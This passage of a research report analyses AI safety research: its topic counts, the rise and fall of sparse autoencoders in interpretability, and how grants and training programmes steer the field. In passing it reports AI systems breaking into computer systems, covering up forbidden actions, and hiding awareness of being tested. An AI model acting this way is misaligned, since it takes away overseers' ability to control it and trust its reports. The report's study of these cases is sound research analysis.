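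Silva and Oduro's data better support their claim about what safety research leaves out. Only 11% of safety abstracts mention harm to people or social groups, compared with 78% of ethics abstracts. Eight of the 2,182 safety papers mention race, and none mentions Black communities. These differences result partly from the definitions, which put most research on social bias in the ethics class, whatever its authors call it. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this problem and offer checks they consider independent of the classes. But one check, the number of safety papers that mention race, isn't really independent, because a paper mainly about racial bias would usually have been classed as ethics.

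A second check, of the vocabulary each abstract used for racial harm regardless of its class, is more convincing. It found safety terms in only 3 of 254 papers focused on race. This was true even of papers showing that filters for toxic language, a common safety measure, work badly for speakers of African American English. The researchers who studied these filters evidently didn't see their subject as safety, or didn't expect safety researchers to read their work. The check covers only titles and abstracts, so it may miss discussions of safety further into a paper.

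Displacement is more plausible inside the companies than at the conferences. Strauss and colleagues report that corporate research on bias has shrunk while work on alignment and testing has grown, leaving research on ethics and bias almost entirely to academics. They attribute the change to commercial incentives and to a philosophy that emphasises the risk of human extinction, but their paper counts can't distinguish between these causes. The counts would look the same whether a company stopped studying bias because the results embarrassed it or because it moved its researchers to alignment.

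## Case studies: which safety problems the new work takes up

A few topics account for most safety papers at the main machine learning conferences. The Tracker includes 2,328 safety papers from 2019 to 2026, and its makers used a language model to assign each to one of 17 topics.

| Topic | What the researchers do | Papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Explain what happens inside a model | 657 |
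| Alignment training | Train models to behave as people intend, for example with human ratings | 457 |
| Adversarial robustness | Make models withstand inputs designed to make them fail | 298 |
| Red-teaming | Attack models on purpose to find harmful behaviour | 286 |
| Safeguards | Build filters and other barriers against misuse | 199 |
| Scalable oversight | Look for ways to supervise AI systems that know more than their supervisors | 164 |
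| Dangerous-capability evaluations | Test whether a model could, say, help with a cyberattack | 55 |
| Monitoring | Watch models in use for signs of bad behaviour | 53 |
| Multi-agent safety | Study risks from AI systems that interact | 45 |
| Scheming and deception | Study whether models hide their aims or mislead people | 34 |
| Agent foundations | Develop mathematical theories of goal-directed agents | 27 |
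| Policy and governance | Study rules for AI and its developers | 26 |
| Control | Limit the harm a model could do even if it were trying to cause it | 9 |
| Strategy and forecasting | Predict how AI will develop and plan for it | 8 |
| Model organisms | Train models to misbehave on purpose, to see how misbehaviour arises | 5 |
| Biorisk | Study how AI could help people make biological weapons | 3 |
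| AI welfare | Ask whether AI systems have interests that deserve protection | 2 |

The four largest topics make up 73% of the papers. Three percent are on scheming, agent foundations, control or model organisms, the topics closest to the fear that a capable AI system might pursue aims of its own. Adversarial robustness was the largest topic from 2020 to 2022, and interpretability overtook it in 2023. Work on scheming, monitoring and dangerous capabilities grew from almost nothing.

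The counts for small topics are less reliable than those for large ones. The Tracker counts each study under only one topic, so a study that looks inside a model for signs of deception might count only as interpretability. It also leaves out work published outside the three conferences, so a topic with five papers may be more active than it appears. Interpretability is the best topic to follow in detail because it is the largest and because its researchers have changed direction twice since 2023 and left a record of their reasons.

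### Anthropic's sparse autoencoders

A language model contains many layers of units called neurons. Each neuron produces a number, its activation, for every piece of text the model reads. Interpretability researchers first hoped to learn what each neuron responds to, but many neurons seemed to respond to unrelated things. A famous example, from an image-recognition model, responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The leading explanation was superposition, the idea that a network with more concepts than neurons uses the same neurons for unrelated concepts, so a neuron can't be understood by itself.

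Two results from 2023 seemed to confirm that trying to explain individual neurons was hopeless. Nick Cammarata recalls in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* (2026) that the median neuron in a small Anthropic model scored 0 out of 14 for how well a person could explain it. An OpenAI project that Cammarata had started could explain only about 1.7% of neurons, even by its most generous measure.

Anthropic's alternative was the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that learns to describe the activations of the first. It takes the activations *x* from one layer, converts them into a much longer list of numbers *f*₁, *f*₂ and so on, called features, and then tries to rebuild the original activations from the features. If *x̂* is the rebuilt version, training minimises

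‖*x* − *x̂*‖² + *λ*(*f*₁ + *f*₂ + …)

The first term penalises inaccurate rebuilding. The second penalises using many features at once, so nearly all of them are zero for any given text. The number *λ* sets the balance between the two.

Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and the model represents cats by the activations (1, 0), cars by (−0.5, 0.87) and bridges by (−0.5, −0.87). The first neuron changes with all three concepts and the second with cars and bridges, so neither has a clear meaning. An SAE with three features can give each concept its own feature and describe a text about cars with a single number.

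In 2023 Anthropic used this method to split 512 neurons of a one-layer model into more than 4,000 features, many of which people could easily name. In 2024 it found millions of features in Claude 3 Sonnet, a model the public was already using, including one that responded to the Golden Gate Bridge. Cognitive Revolution's *Popular Mechanistic Interpretability Goodfire Lights the Way to AI Safety* recounts how Anthropic set that feature artificially high and let people talk to the resulting model, known as Golden Gate Claude, which kept bringing up the bridge.

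This was a flagship result within safety research, and academics could follow it up by training their own SAEs on small open models. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (April 2024) described mechanistic interpretability as a small but fast-growing field. However, SAEs can explain only some of the later growth, and not how interpretability became the largest safety topic, because researchers had submitted their papers for the 2023 conferences before Anthropic's first SAE paper came out in October 2023.

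Much of the follow-up work tried to connect features into circuits, the chains of steps by which a model reaches an answer. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, pointed out that an SAE feature usually combines a huge number of neurons, which makes circuits very hard to trace. Their transcoders reproduce what a layer does to its input instead of just describing its activations. Anthropic (2025) first found features and then the circuits that link them. Researchers from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Goodfire and two other organisations, including Lindsey and Ameisen, then jointly replicated and extended that circuit tracing.

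### Simpler methods did as well

Some interpretability researchers had doubts about SAEs early on. In July 2024, Bushnaq estimated in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* that replacing a language model's activations with an SAE's reconstructions usually made the model's predictions as poor as those of one trained with less than a tenth, or even a hundredth, of the computing power. Bushnaq thought few outsiders realised this, partly because most papers reported the damage on a scale that made it look small.

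Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind then tested SAEs on a practical safety task, detecting harmful intent in users' requests, including requests unlike the training examples. They compared SAEs with linear probes, which are among the simplest classifiers. These multiply each activation by a weight, add up the results and check whether the total passes a threshold. The probes needed little compute and did better, and the team made basic research on SAEs a lower priority.

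Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested SAEs under difficult conditions that ought to favor them and found no consistent advantage. Simple methods also matched SAEs at tasks such as spotting poor-quality datasets. Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda worked on both this study and DeepMind's, so the two are not fully independent. But neither team wanted a reason to drop SAEs. In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, Kantamneni's group wrote that "we really wanted SAEs to win". They had repeatedly believed promising early results, but the advantage vanished each time they found a stronger method to compare against.

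They also warned that how well an SAE rebuilds activations, which newer designs had been improving, may be a poor guide to its usefulness. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) later tested this on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data but recovered only 7–9% of the true features. Real models may differ from the artificial data, but this is a serious problem for follow-up work that used better rebuilding as its evidence of progress.

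By December 2025, DeepMind's team had changed its approach from ambitious reverse-engineering to "pragmatic interpretability", which means starting from a safety problem and measuring whether a method helps with it (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*).

Anthropic made a similar change about a year later. In *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025), it had called interpretability one of its "highest-risk, highest-reward investments", but noted that a person needed a few hours to understand the circuits behind a prompt of only tens of words. On 3 December 2026, Lindsey reported in *Interpretability team priorities update* that Anthropic's team had moved away from trying to fully understand models. The team now mostly does work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months.

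Lindsey's reasons have more to do with new models than with the failure of SAEs. Claude models had broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and Anthropic needed to find out why. Its newest models can also solve harder problems without writing out their reasoning, so reading what a model writes may reveal less about what it is doing. In this case, capable models led interpretability researchers to take up urgent safety problems rather than leave safety work, though they did less longer-term work as a result.

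### The return to neurons

Some researchers have meanwhile gone back to individual neurons. In January, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that a model's computations could be described as sparsely with neurons as with SAE features. In October, Cammarata, now at the interpretability company Goodfire, went further and argued that the field had misread its original evidence.

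Cammarata retrained Inception v1, the image-recognition model in which researchers had found the cat-and-car neuron. In the original, almost none of the neurons in the last layer made sense. In the retrained version, which had later design improvements but the same size and training data, 99–100% of them did. Cammarata concluded that the original neurons had been hard to understand because of flaws in the model's design and weak tools. The cat-and-car neuron turned out to respond to a V shape that cats and cars share, according to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review.

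Cammarata estimates that roughly 90% of neurons in Qwen3-32B, an open language model, have one main job and about 7% have two related jobs, counting positive and negative activations separately. Cammarata thinks many neurons appear to mix jobs because they branched out during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and eventually "do it yourself", which does not contain the sequence "iy". Cammarata acknowledges that the percentages depend on what counts as one job.

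Anthropic soon published supporting evidence. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what each neuron adds to a model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron activates for two seemingly unrelated things, the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the Gospel of John, and adds the word "John" in both cases. A neuron contributed two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of the cases they sampled.

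Their companion study, *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (2026), is more useful for judging whether neurons will help with safety. Shone and Dunlap report that neurons usually detected harmful text less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples, though they did better than keyword searches. Neurons could steer a model's behaviour about as well as trained methods, and they helped an auditor find behaviours hidden in a model. These results are better than the ones that discouraged DeepMind from pursuing SAEs, because neurons need no additional training.

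Others doubt that Cammarata's findings change much. *Media Monitor* reports that Christopher Potts of Stanford considered the essay little more than a hunch and thought it left the underlying problems as hard as before. Jacob Hilton estimated that people understand less than 0.01% of how the best models work. This estimate and the 90% estimate can both be true, because someone can know every worker's job in a factory without knowing how the factory makes a car.

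The number of neurons involved may be the harder obstacle. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (2026), Tigges, Kowal and colleagues at Goodfire tested how few neurons one model needs by keeping only the most active 320 of 4,096 in the parts of the model handling each piece of text. The model's prediction error rose by 2.9%. In *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher inneratom-ai allowed the same rise in 23 open models. The share of neurons needed fell from 37.9% in the smallest Gemma 3 model to 21.5% in the largest, but the largest still needed about 20 times as many neurons as the smallest. If that trend continues, a person tracing what a very large model does will have more neurons to follow, even if each one is clear.

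### Waste or trial and error

The argument that researchers wasted years by following Anthropic into SAEs starts with how little evidence the approach rested on. In 2019 Cammarata and Chris Olah found a circuit in which a car concept appeared to spread into unrelated neurons for dogs. They published it as their example of superposition, and Cammarata knows of no other published circuit of that kind. No one showed until January 2026 that neurons were as sparse as SAE features. Linear probes already existed and took little compute, so researchers could have compared SAEs with them from the start.

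However, researchers had reasonable grounds for leaving neurons in 2023. They had worse tools for explaining neurons and had studied older or smaller models, and Cammarata attributes part of the recent success to changes in both. The main objections to SAEs also came from researchers who had worked hard to make them succeed. DeepMind's team reported its negative results less than a year after the Claude 3 Sonnet paper, which is fast for a research programme with so many people and so much prestige behind it.

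Work on SAEs has also led to a usable method. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) keeps the idea of compressing and rebuilding activations but replaces the list of features with ordinary text. One copy of a language model describes an activation in words, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description. In tests of Claude Opus 4.6 before its release, the method revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention it. Kantamneni had led the study that found no consistent advantage for SAEs, so some of the same researchers have applied the lessons of that work to the new method.

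The first few SAE papers therefore look like ordinary trial and error. The avoidable waste came later, when many groups improved the same kind of tool without checking it against simpler ones. In Hopenhayn and Squintani's terms, each additional group added little because all of them relied on the same assumption and often on the same measure of success. Nobody has estimated how many years of research this wasted.

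The return to neurons could repeat the mistake. Within six weeks of Cammarata's essay, Goodfire, Anthropic and several independent writers had published on the subject, though Arora's paper shows that interest had begun earlier. The rewards for this work are already large. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* (2026) reports that OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in Cammarata's work during talks about buying or partnering with Goodfire. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) notes that outsiders can't tell whether the findings hold for the companies' own models, whose designs are secret.

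### Looking where the light is

Critics of interpretability's popularity mostly object to how researchers came to choose it. Hendrycks blames Anthropic and sympathetic grantmakers, while Saphra and Wiegreffe point to students looking for advisors and funders looking for people to fund. Transformer also reports a complaint from language researchers that newcomers to mechanistic interpretability don't engage with mainstream conferences and so tend to "reinvent" existing methods. The success of linear probes supports this complaint somewhat, since language researchers had been using probes for years before SAEs appeared.

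In December 2024, the independent alignment researcher John Wentworth made the broader accusation, in *The Field of AI Alignment*, that most safety researchers work on easy problems instead of those that humanity must solve to survive. He compared the field to a drunk who loses his keys in a park but searches under a streetlight because he can see there.

His main explanation is that people leave problems on which they make no progress, so most of a field ends up working on problems that yield results quickly, even if nobody chooses badly. One newcomer might spend a few months on how to make an AI system reveal everything it knows, even when nobody can check its answers, then correctly realise that she is getting nowhere and leave for policy work. Another might study debate, in which AI systems argue opposing sides so that a person can judge between them. He produces some small results, feels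 encouraged and gets another grant.

Differences in dropout rates can leave far more people working on easy problems than on hard ones, even when newcomers have no preference. Suppose 100 people start on an easy problem and 100 on a hard one, and each year 80% of the first group continue but only 20% of the second. After three years, 51 people are working on the easy problem and one on the hard one. Paper counts would not show most of these departures, because people who leave without results don't publish.

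Wentworth also thinks researchers avoid the hardest problems when they can't see how to begin, then find reasons why an easier version is worthwhile. He adds that the head of an AI company will tend to adopt whichever theory of safety lets the company keep racing. He proposes recruiting people with roughly the technical ability of a physics postdoc and letting them form a community largely separate from the existing one.

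These arguments explain why people would gather on easy problems, but not why those problems are the wrong ones. Wentworth acknowledges that under his selection model the easy problems could turn out to be the right ones. His post takes the field's failure as given and links to other essays that argue for it. A LessWrong reviewer replied that much of what Wentworth calls streetlighting is sensible, because if two problems matter equally, people should start with the one they can make progress on. The reviewer also thought Wentworth had misjudged the technical backgrounds of people in safety training programmes. The Tracker's count of 657 papers on interpretability and 27 on agent foundations is consistent with both streetlighting and a reasonable preference for tractable work.

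In a 2026 series, Richard Ngo blames the field's leaders more directly. He worked at DeepMind and later in AI governance, and now does agent foundations research, which he admits gives him a stake in the argument. He thinks alignment researchers have largely stopped looking for deep scientific principles and instead work on gradually improving existing systems. He considers agent foundations the only part of the field still consistently looking for such principles, although some interpretability research might also lead to them.

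Ngo also blames academic publishing, because researchers who must publish regularly favour questions that fit into a single paper. He says that for years reinforcement learning theorists mostly studied problems small enough to list every situation in a table, because they could prove more about them. In *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, he argues that alignment researchers did so much to make AI more capable that the distinction between alignment and capabilities research lost most of its meaning.

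Readers of the series raised two main objections. The first was that foundational work has produced little anyone can use. An early contributor to agent foundations called it an extremely fun field of mathematics with little connection to the AI systems companies are now building. The second came from another reader, who doubted that intelligence is simple enough to be described by anything like the laws of physics. Ngo replied that people could have said the same about motion before Newton, and that few researchers have seriously tried.

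The other objection was that theorists often need working machines to study. One reader pointed out that steam engines came more than a century before thermodynamics. Another answered that James Watt's improved engine depended on Joseph Black's earlier research on heat, so theory also contributed to better engines.

The history of SAEs gives some support to the defenders of tractable work. Researchers tested SAEs on real models, found them disappointing and changed course. Researchers in agent foundations have no comparable test, so a mistaken theory could survive much longer. But the feedback on SAEs helped only after researchers measured usefulness instead of how well an SAE rebuilt activations. For a problem like controlling an AI system far more capable than people, the useful measurement may not be available in time. The disagreement therefore depends largely on how much future systems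 will resemble present ones. If they fail in similar ways, researchers will learn a good deal from today's experiments, and the small number of theorists matters less.

### Safety scores that rise with capability

A benchmark can count as a safety test even if any improvement to a model raises the model's score on it. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Hendrycks and colleagues (2024) examined how common this is. They combined each model's results on general tests of knowledge and reasoning into one capability score, then checked how closely safety benchmark scores followed it across dozens of models. Scores on many safety benchmarks followed it closely, and many also rose with the computing power used in training. The researchers warn that companies could use such benchmarks to present ordinary progress as safety progress, which they call "safetywashing".

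An improvement in safety can be real even when there is a close match, since a model that knows more may make fewer false statements. But if the score would have gone up anyway, safety researchers deserve little credit for it, and a funder has little reason to pay for more of the same work. To show that a training method itself improves safety, researchers would need to compare equally capable models trained with and without it.

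This matters most for alignment training, the second-largest topic in the Tracker's count. Companies have commercial reasons to train on human ratings, regardless of the effect on safety. The benchmark results do not show how many of the 457 papers have this problem, because a paper can use a poor benchmark and still contain a good method.

Under the most pessimistic assumption, none of the 457 papers count as safety research and all of them appeared in 2025 and 2026. Safety's share of papers in those two years would then fall from 7.2% to 5.3%, still more than three times its share in 2023. Counting alignment training as safety research can therefore inflate the total, but it can't explain most of the recent growth.

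### Who checks the results

Additional papers on a safety problem are worth less if nobody checks them. In a July 2026 pilot reported in *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research*, Navaie (2026) looked for signs of careful practice in ten alignment papers. Four were about training on human feedback, three about red-teaming and safety tests, two about mechanistic interpretability and one about robustness. Nine discussed their limitations, and four reported worst-case results or the results of deliberate attacks. None cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external attempt to break its central claim.

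With only ten papers, the true rate of such checks could be as high as about 28%. Navaie also coded every paper alone, although a larger study of at least 30 papers with a second coder is under way. A more basic problem is that a new paper can rarely cite a replication of itself, because other people have to read it before they can repeat the work. For example, inneratom-ai's test of 23 models appeared 18 days after the Goodfire paper it checked. The pilot shows that authors seldom arrange outside checks before they publish, but it is weak evidence of how often others check the work afterwards.

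Interpretability results do get checked later, as the tests of SAEs and the replications of circuit tracing show. Such checks may be scarcer for scheming. Transformer quotes a group of critics who say that a small, overlapping set of authors writes most of the papers claiming to find scheming, and that those authors already expected very capable AI to arrive soon. The critics take the danger seriously but fear a repeat of the ape-language studies of 50 years ago, in which researchers read too much into what the animals did. The three conferences had only 34 papers on scheming and deception in eight years, which suggests that few researchers outside that small set of authors are testing their claims there.

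## Attempts to steer: what grants and training programmes changed

Very few of the Tracker's safety papers are about control or scheming. A funder who wants more work on these problems can pay established researchers to change topic, or train people who haven't settled on one yet. Economists have studied the first approach closely, though mostly in medicine.

### The price of a change of topic

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) runs open competitions in which scientists can propose almost anything. It also issues targeted calls, which set aside money for a particular subject, such as new tools for studying the microbes in the human body. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) used 453 of these targeted calls from 2006 to 2009 to estimate how much money it takes to get a scientist to change research direction.

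Myers compared the text of each call with each scientist's earlier publications. Two documents count as similar if they share many terms, and rare terms count for more, so a shared mention of Zika says more than a shared mention of viruses. He then estimated the chance that scientist *i* applies to call *j* as

*α* + *σ* × similarity*ᵢⱼ* + *φ* × money*ⱼ* + *δ* × expected rivals*ᵢⱼ*

The last term matters because a large sum attracts rivals, who make applying less worthwhile. Without this term, scientists would look much less interested in money than they are. The ratio of *σ* to *φ* is the amount of money that makes up for a loss of similarity.

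An example from Myers's appendix shows how large that amount is. A virologist has just tested a Zika vaccine in rhesus monkeys. Testing a dengue vaccine in the same species would be a close follow-up. Developing a vaccine against a monkey relative of HIV would be about one standard deviation less similar, which is only as far as NIH applicants typically move. To make the second project as attractive as the first, a funder would have to quadruple its expected funding (the size of the grant multiplied by the chance of winning it). According to the abstract of an earlier draft, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), the cost is an extra $1 million a year.

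Targeted calls mostly attract researchers who already work on similar topics. *Nudging science in new directions* (American Economic Association, 2020) reports that being in the top 1% for similarity to a call's topic had roughly 100 times as much effect on the decision to apply as being at the 80th percentile.

Myers (2024), in *The Economics of Science*, reports that scientists who won targeted grants made significant and lasting changes to the direction of their research, and that these grants led to at least as many publications as open ones. Targeted grants also seem to attract more productive scientists, which may more than offset the grants' extra cost.

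The estimate may understate how responsive scientists are to money, because the NIH may have offered the most money for the least attractive subjects. NIH staff told Myers that they often used calls to fund subjects on which the agency had no active grants. The calls were also fairly small, so the results may not hold for a much larger programme.

Changing research topics is probably easier in AI than in biomedicine. A single piece of biomedical equipment can cost more than $100,000, while an AI researcher can often use the same code and models on a new topic. Language researchers also turned to ChatGPT quickly, which suggests that they could switch easily. That ease helps funders who want to bring people into safety research, but it also makes it easier for the next flagship result to draw those people away.

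### The penalty for moving

A researcher who changes topic may also lose influence. In *The pivot penalty in research* (2025), Ryan Hill, Carolyn Stein and colleagues measured how far millions of papers and patents departed from their authors' earlier work. For papers, they compared the journals each one cited with those its authors had cited before. The measure ranges from no move, when a paper cites the same journals in the same proportions, to the largest move, when it cites none of them.

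"The pivot penalty in research" found that the impact of scientists' work fell steeply the further they moved from their earlier research, and that this penalty has grown over five decades. The penalty also appeared among scientists who turned to Covid-19. This is useful because people who change topic in ordinary times may do so when their old ideas have run out, whereas the pandemic gave almost everyone a reason to move at once.

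The Unjournal's *Evaluation 1 of "Adaptability and the Pivot Penalty in Science and Technology"* (2025), a review of an earlier version, praised the data but cautioned that the rewards for moving may arrive at a different time from other rewards and that journals' preferences may have changed. The reviewer also objected that the study contained little about the benefits of moving, and questioned measuring moves by journals instead of fields. Using journals is a particular problem for AI, where papers on vision, language and safety cite many of the same conferences, so a researcher could switch from studying game-playing programs to studying deceptive chatbots and barely register as having moved.

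The study therefore gives some reason to expect that newcomers' safety papers will have less impact than their earlier work, but it does not provide a good estimate of how much less. Newcomers bear this loss themselves, and a one-year grant does little to offset it.

### Sums and sources

Coefficient Giving, called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, is the largest philanthropic funder in the Tracker's data. Transformer reports that it had given more than $205 million since January 2024 to groups working on the transition to very powerful AI, or a little over $100 million a year. The recipients included non-profits, universities and individuals, so only part of this paid for technical research. At Myers's price, the whole sum would move about a hundred established biomedical scientists one small step each. Even if AI researchers are much cheaper to move, the money will pay for more safety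 work if it goes to people who already want to do it.

Much of the safety funding supports organisations set up to do safety work. *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs* (Stan, 2026) reports a $36 million grant to Redwood Research, a non-profit known for its work on control. After OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face, Redwood was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in to investigate. Counting papers would leave out this kind of work, which may be among the most useful things the grant paid for.

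Transformer says that US federal agencies have shown little interest in alignment research. The British government has shown more, and its AI Security Institute launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with £15 million for outside researchers. Those grants came too late to explain many of the Tracker's 2026 papers, because authors had to submit the papers by January.

Another British agency, the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), runs a programme called Safeguarded AI. ARIA's *Funded projects* describes teams with expertise in category theory, a branch of abstract mathematics, and in formal verification, which means proving that a system meets its specification. Recruiting such teams is sensible if Myers's results carry over, because mathematicians can join and keep using their existing skills.

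AI companies also offer support, often as computing power. Thinking Machines Lab's *Announcing Safety Research Grants* (2026) offers up to $50,000 in credits for Tinker, its own service, to people studying the safety of models that anyone can download. Under the race model, such credits could help a student who has a good idea but no hardware, but are unlikely to persuade a professor to change fields.

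Far more money may be coming. Coefficient's chief executive, Alexander Berger, expects AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both list on the stock market, according to Stan. Anthropic listed in November. The $40 billion covers every cause, but if 1% went to AI safety, that would be $400 million a year, nearly four times Coefficient's recent rate.

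Flagship results can also bring effort into safety research by raising the value of AI companies, since some of their shareholders give money to safety. If those companies lost value, this funding could shrink. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, asks what would happen if the leading labs lost, say, 80% of their value within two years, since several of the main donors seem to have much of their wealth tied to AI. One commenter thought this might be tolerable, because safety funding may matter less if AI progress has stalled. But share prices can fall for reasons unrelated to how dangerous the technology is.

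### MATS and the supply of newcomers

People at the start of their careers have little earlier work to abandon, so neither the price of moving nor the pivot penalty should affect them much. Training programmes aim at this group. The best known, MATS (ML Alignment & Theory Scholars), pairs early-career researchers with mentors. The publication Transformer reports that applications to MATS rose roughly twentyfold in three years and that its admission rate is now almost as low as Harvard's.

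The increase in applications shows how attractive safety research has become, but MATS may not be the cause. Safety papers at the Tracker's three conferences grew at a similar pace, about 15-fold between 2022 and 2025, and ChatGPT could have driven both increases. The number of applications can also overstate how many people are interested, because some apply more than once.

The low admission rate suggests that places and mentors are scarcer than willing newcomers. If so, money spent on mentors would do more good than advertising safety research to more students. Training a mentor takes years, which may be a problem if donations quadruple quickly.

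MATS leads 48 of the Tracker's papers, more than any other organisation on its list, followed by the Canadian institute Mila with 46 and Google DeepMind with 42. This ranking favours MATS, because the Tracker can credit a training programme that appears only in the acknowledgements but credits a company only if its staff led the work. If any affiliation counts, Google DeepMind appears on 107 papers, OpenAI on 74 and Anthropic on 51.

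The 48 papers also don't show what MATS added, since people good enough to get in might have written safety papers anyway. A fair test would compare applicants who narrowly got in with those who narrowly missed out, and count how many in each group were still working on safety a few years later.

### Whether funding seeded the field

The Tracker searched the full text of about 2,300 safety papers for links to a list of safety organisations, training programmes and funders, and confirmed a link for about 600. Open Philanthropy was thanked in 120 papers. The next philanthropic funder, the Long-Term Future Fund, was thanked in 10, and the Future of Life Institute in 8.

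| | Papers searched | Papers with a link | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 9 | 5 | 56% |
| 2019–2025 | about 1,350 | about 450 | about 33% |
| 2026 (two conferences) | 954 | 150 | 16% |

The middle row comes from subtracting the 2026 figures from the rounded totals. In 2026 there were 804 papers with no known link, almost as many as in the previous seven years together.

Most of the recent growth appears to have happened without the dedicated funders. The Tracker draws roughly this conclusion and recommends that future efforts focus on the quality and relevance of safety research rather than the number of papers and researchers. Even if its search had missed half of all links in 2026, the true share would be only about 31%. A bigger worry is that the search covers only funders on a list. If the list is missing new funders, the fall in the share would look steeper than it was.

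Early funding can also contribute to a paper without leaving a visible link. A student might go through a funded programme in 2021, become a professor in 2025 and supervise five safety papers on university money. The search would find no connection, even though the papers might not exist without the programme. Funded groups also produced some of the ideas and tests that later researchers used. If such indirect influence was common, a successful attempt to seed a field would produce a falling share of linked papers.

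The same fall would appear if language models had made safety interesting to people with no connection to Open Philanthropy. The sudden acceleration in 2024 fits this explanation better, because grants to train people usually take years to produce papers. To separate the two explanations, someone could check how many of the people who wrote the 804 papers had trained with funded groups, worked with them or relied heavily on their work. For now, it seems likely that funding kept the field going while it was small, and that the arrival of capable chatbots accounts for more of its later growth.

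### Priorities by agreement

Funders can also try to steer research by publishing a list of priorities. The most international attempt is *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper, Mindermann et al., 2026). Its more than 100 contributors come from 13 countries and include staff of AI companies and government institutes in both China and the West. The report followed a meeting in Singapore in May 2026 and updates one from the year before.

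The report highlights three needs. The first is to prevent and withstand misuse, such as cyberattacks and sexual abuse images. The second is to make openly released models safer, because users can remove their safeguards. The third is to find tests and controls that still work when a model detects that it is being tested or resists oversight. The 2026 edition also gives more weight to society's ability to recover when prevention fails.

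Researchers publish little on some of these priorities at the main conferences. In the Tracker's data, monitoring, dangerous-capability evaluations, scheming and control together have less than a quarter as many papers as interpretability. The Tracker's topics don't match the priorities exactly, and work on misuse also appears under red-teaming and safeguards, but research on models that resist oversight is clearly scarce.

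It is too early to tell whether the report will change this. The first edition followed a meeting in April 2025, only months before the ICLR 2026 submission deadline. The report also comes with no funding, so its contributors can only hope that it will inform funders. Its priorities range from DNA screening to mental health, so a funder could use it to justify many kinds of grants.

More research won't fix every problem on the list. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that child safety suffers mainly from a lack of common standards and adoption. In such areas, persuading companies to use existing methods may achieve more than recruiting another hundred researchers.

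### Prizes, partial results and lotteries

The theory of races suggests several ways to draw people into neglected work. Subsidies have the best evidence. Myers shows that targeted grants redirect the researchers who win them, though at a high price. Prizes might be cheaper because a funder pays only for success. Topics grow faster after a related prize, but Jin and colleagues could not show that the prizes caused the growth. Prizes also require judges who can recognise a solution, which is hard for alignment as a whole.

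Credit for partial results could help with problems that take many years. But in Bergstrom and colleagues' model, it can also let researchers take credit for the easy parts of a problem and then abandon it, so a funder would need to reward the later stages more generously. The case for crediting negative results is stronger. Google DeepMind's finding that sparse autoencoders did worse than simple probes gave other groups good reason to try different methods. But a famous lab can get attention for a disappointing result more easily than a doctoral student can, and there is little evidence on whether extra credit would lead more people to publish negative results.

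How a funder chooses among applicants also matters. *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions* (Gross and Bergstrom, 2019) cites a survey in which academics at leading US universities spent 19% of their research time on grant proposals. In the paper's model, each researcher has a project of a certain value and decides how much effort to put into the proposal. This effort helps the funder pick good projects, but most of it takes time away from science.

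The waste grows as money becomes scarcer. In a version of Gross and Bergstrom's example where reviewers rank proposals perfectly and researchers recover a third of their effort by improving their ideas, the wasted effort equals 58% of the value of the funded research if there is money for 45% of researchers, 78% if there is money for 15%, and 88% if there is money for 5%. These percentages are new calculations from their formulas, and the example is not based on data. But Gross and Bergstrom prove that with perfect reviewers, the benefit of the last grant disappears as the funded share approaches zero. Prestige increases the waste, because people then compete for the grant itself as well as for the chance to do the research.

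One remedy is a partial lottery, in which funders reject weak proposals and choose at random among the rest. Applicants have less reason to polish their proposals, although the average funded project is less valuable. New Zealand's Health Research Council and the Volkswagen Foundation in Germany have used such lotteries for riskier research. Gross and Bergstrom's other suggestion, funding people for their past success, would also save time but seems less suited to safety research, because it favours established researchers over newcomers.

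### Funders' own herds

A funder who can influence what researchers study may draw too many of them into the same area. Some critics already blame grantmakers in part for the popularity of mechanistic interpretability. The risk is greater when one funder dominates, as Open Philanthropy does in the Tracker's acknowledgements, because researchers who disagree with its priorities have few other donors to approach.

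Personal networks can have a similar effect. Transformer, whose main funder is Coefficient, reports that funders and researchers in the field often share offices, friends and former employers. Alex Altair, an independent researcher who had been hiring for a new team, said that taking on someone he already knew was "just so much easier" than vetting a stranger. Hiring acquaintances saves time for people who think they have little, but it also favours applicants who share the assumptions of those already there. The article argues that research gathers in a few clusters as a result.

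Funders can also deliberately look for gaps, as NIH staff did with many of their calls. Through *Project Tailwind*, launched in 2026, Coefficient Giving asks founders to take on critical safety problems "that no one owns". This addresses neglect more directly than another round of grants in popular areas would, though the funder still decides which problems count as critical.

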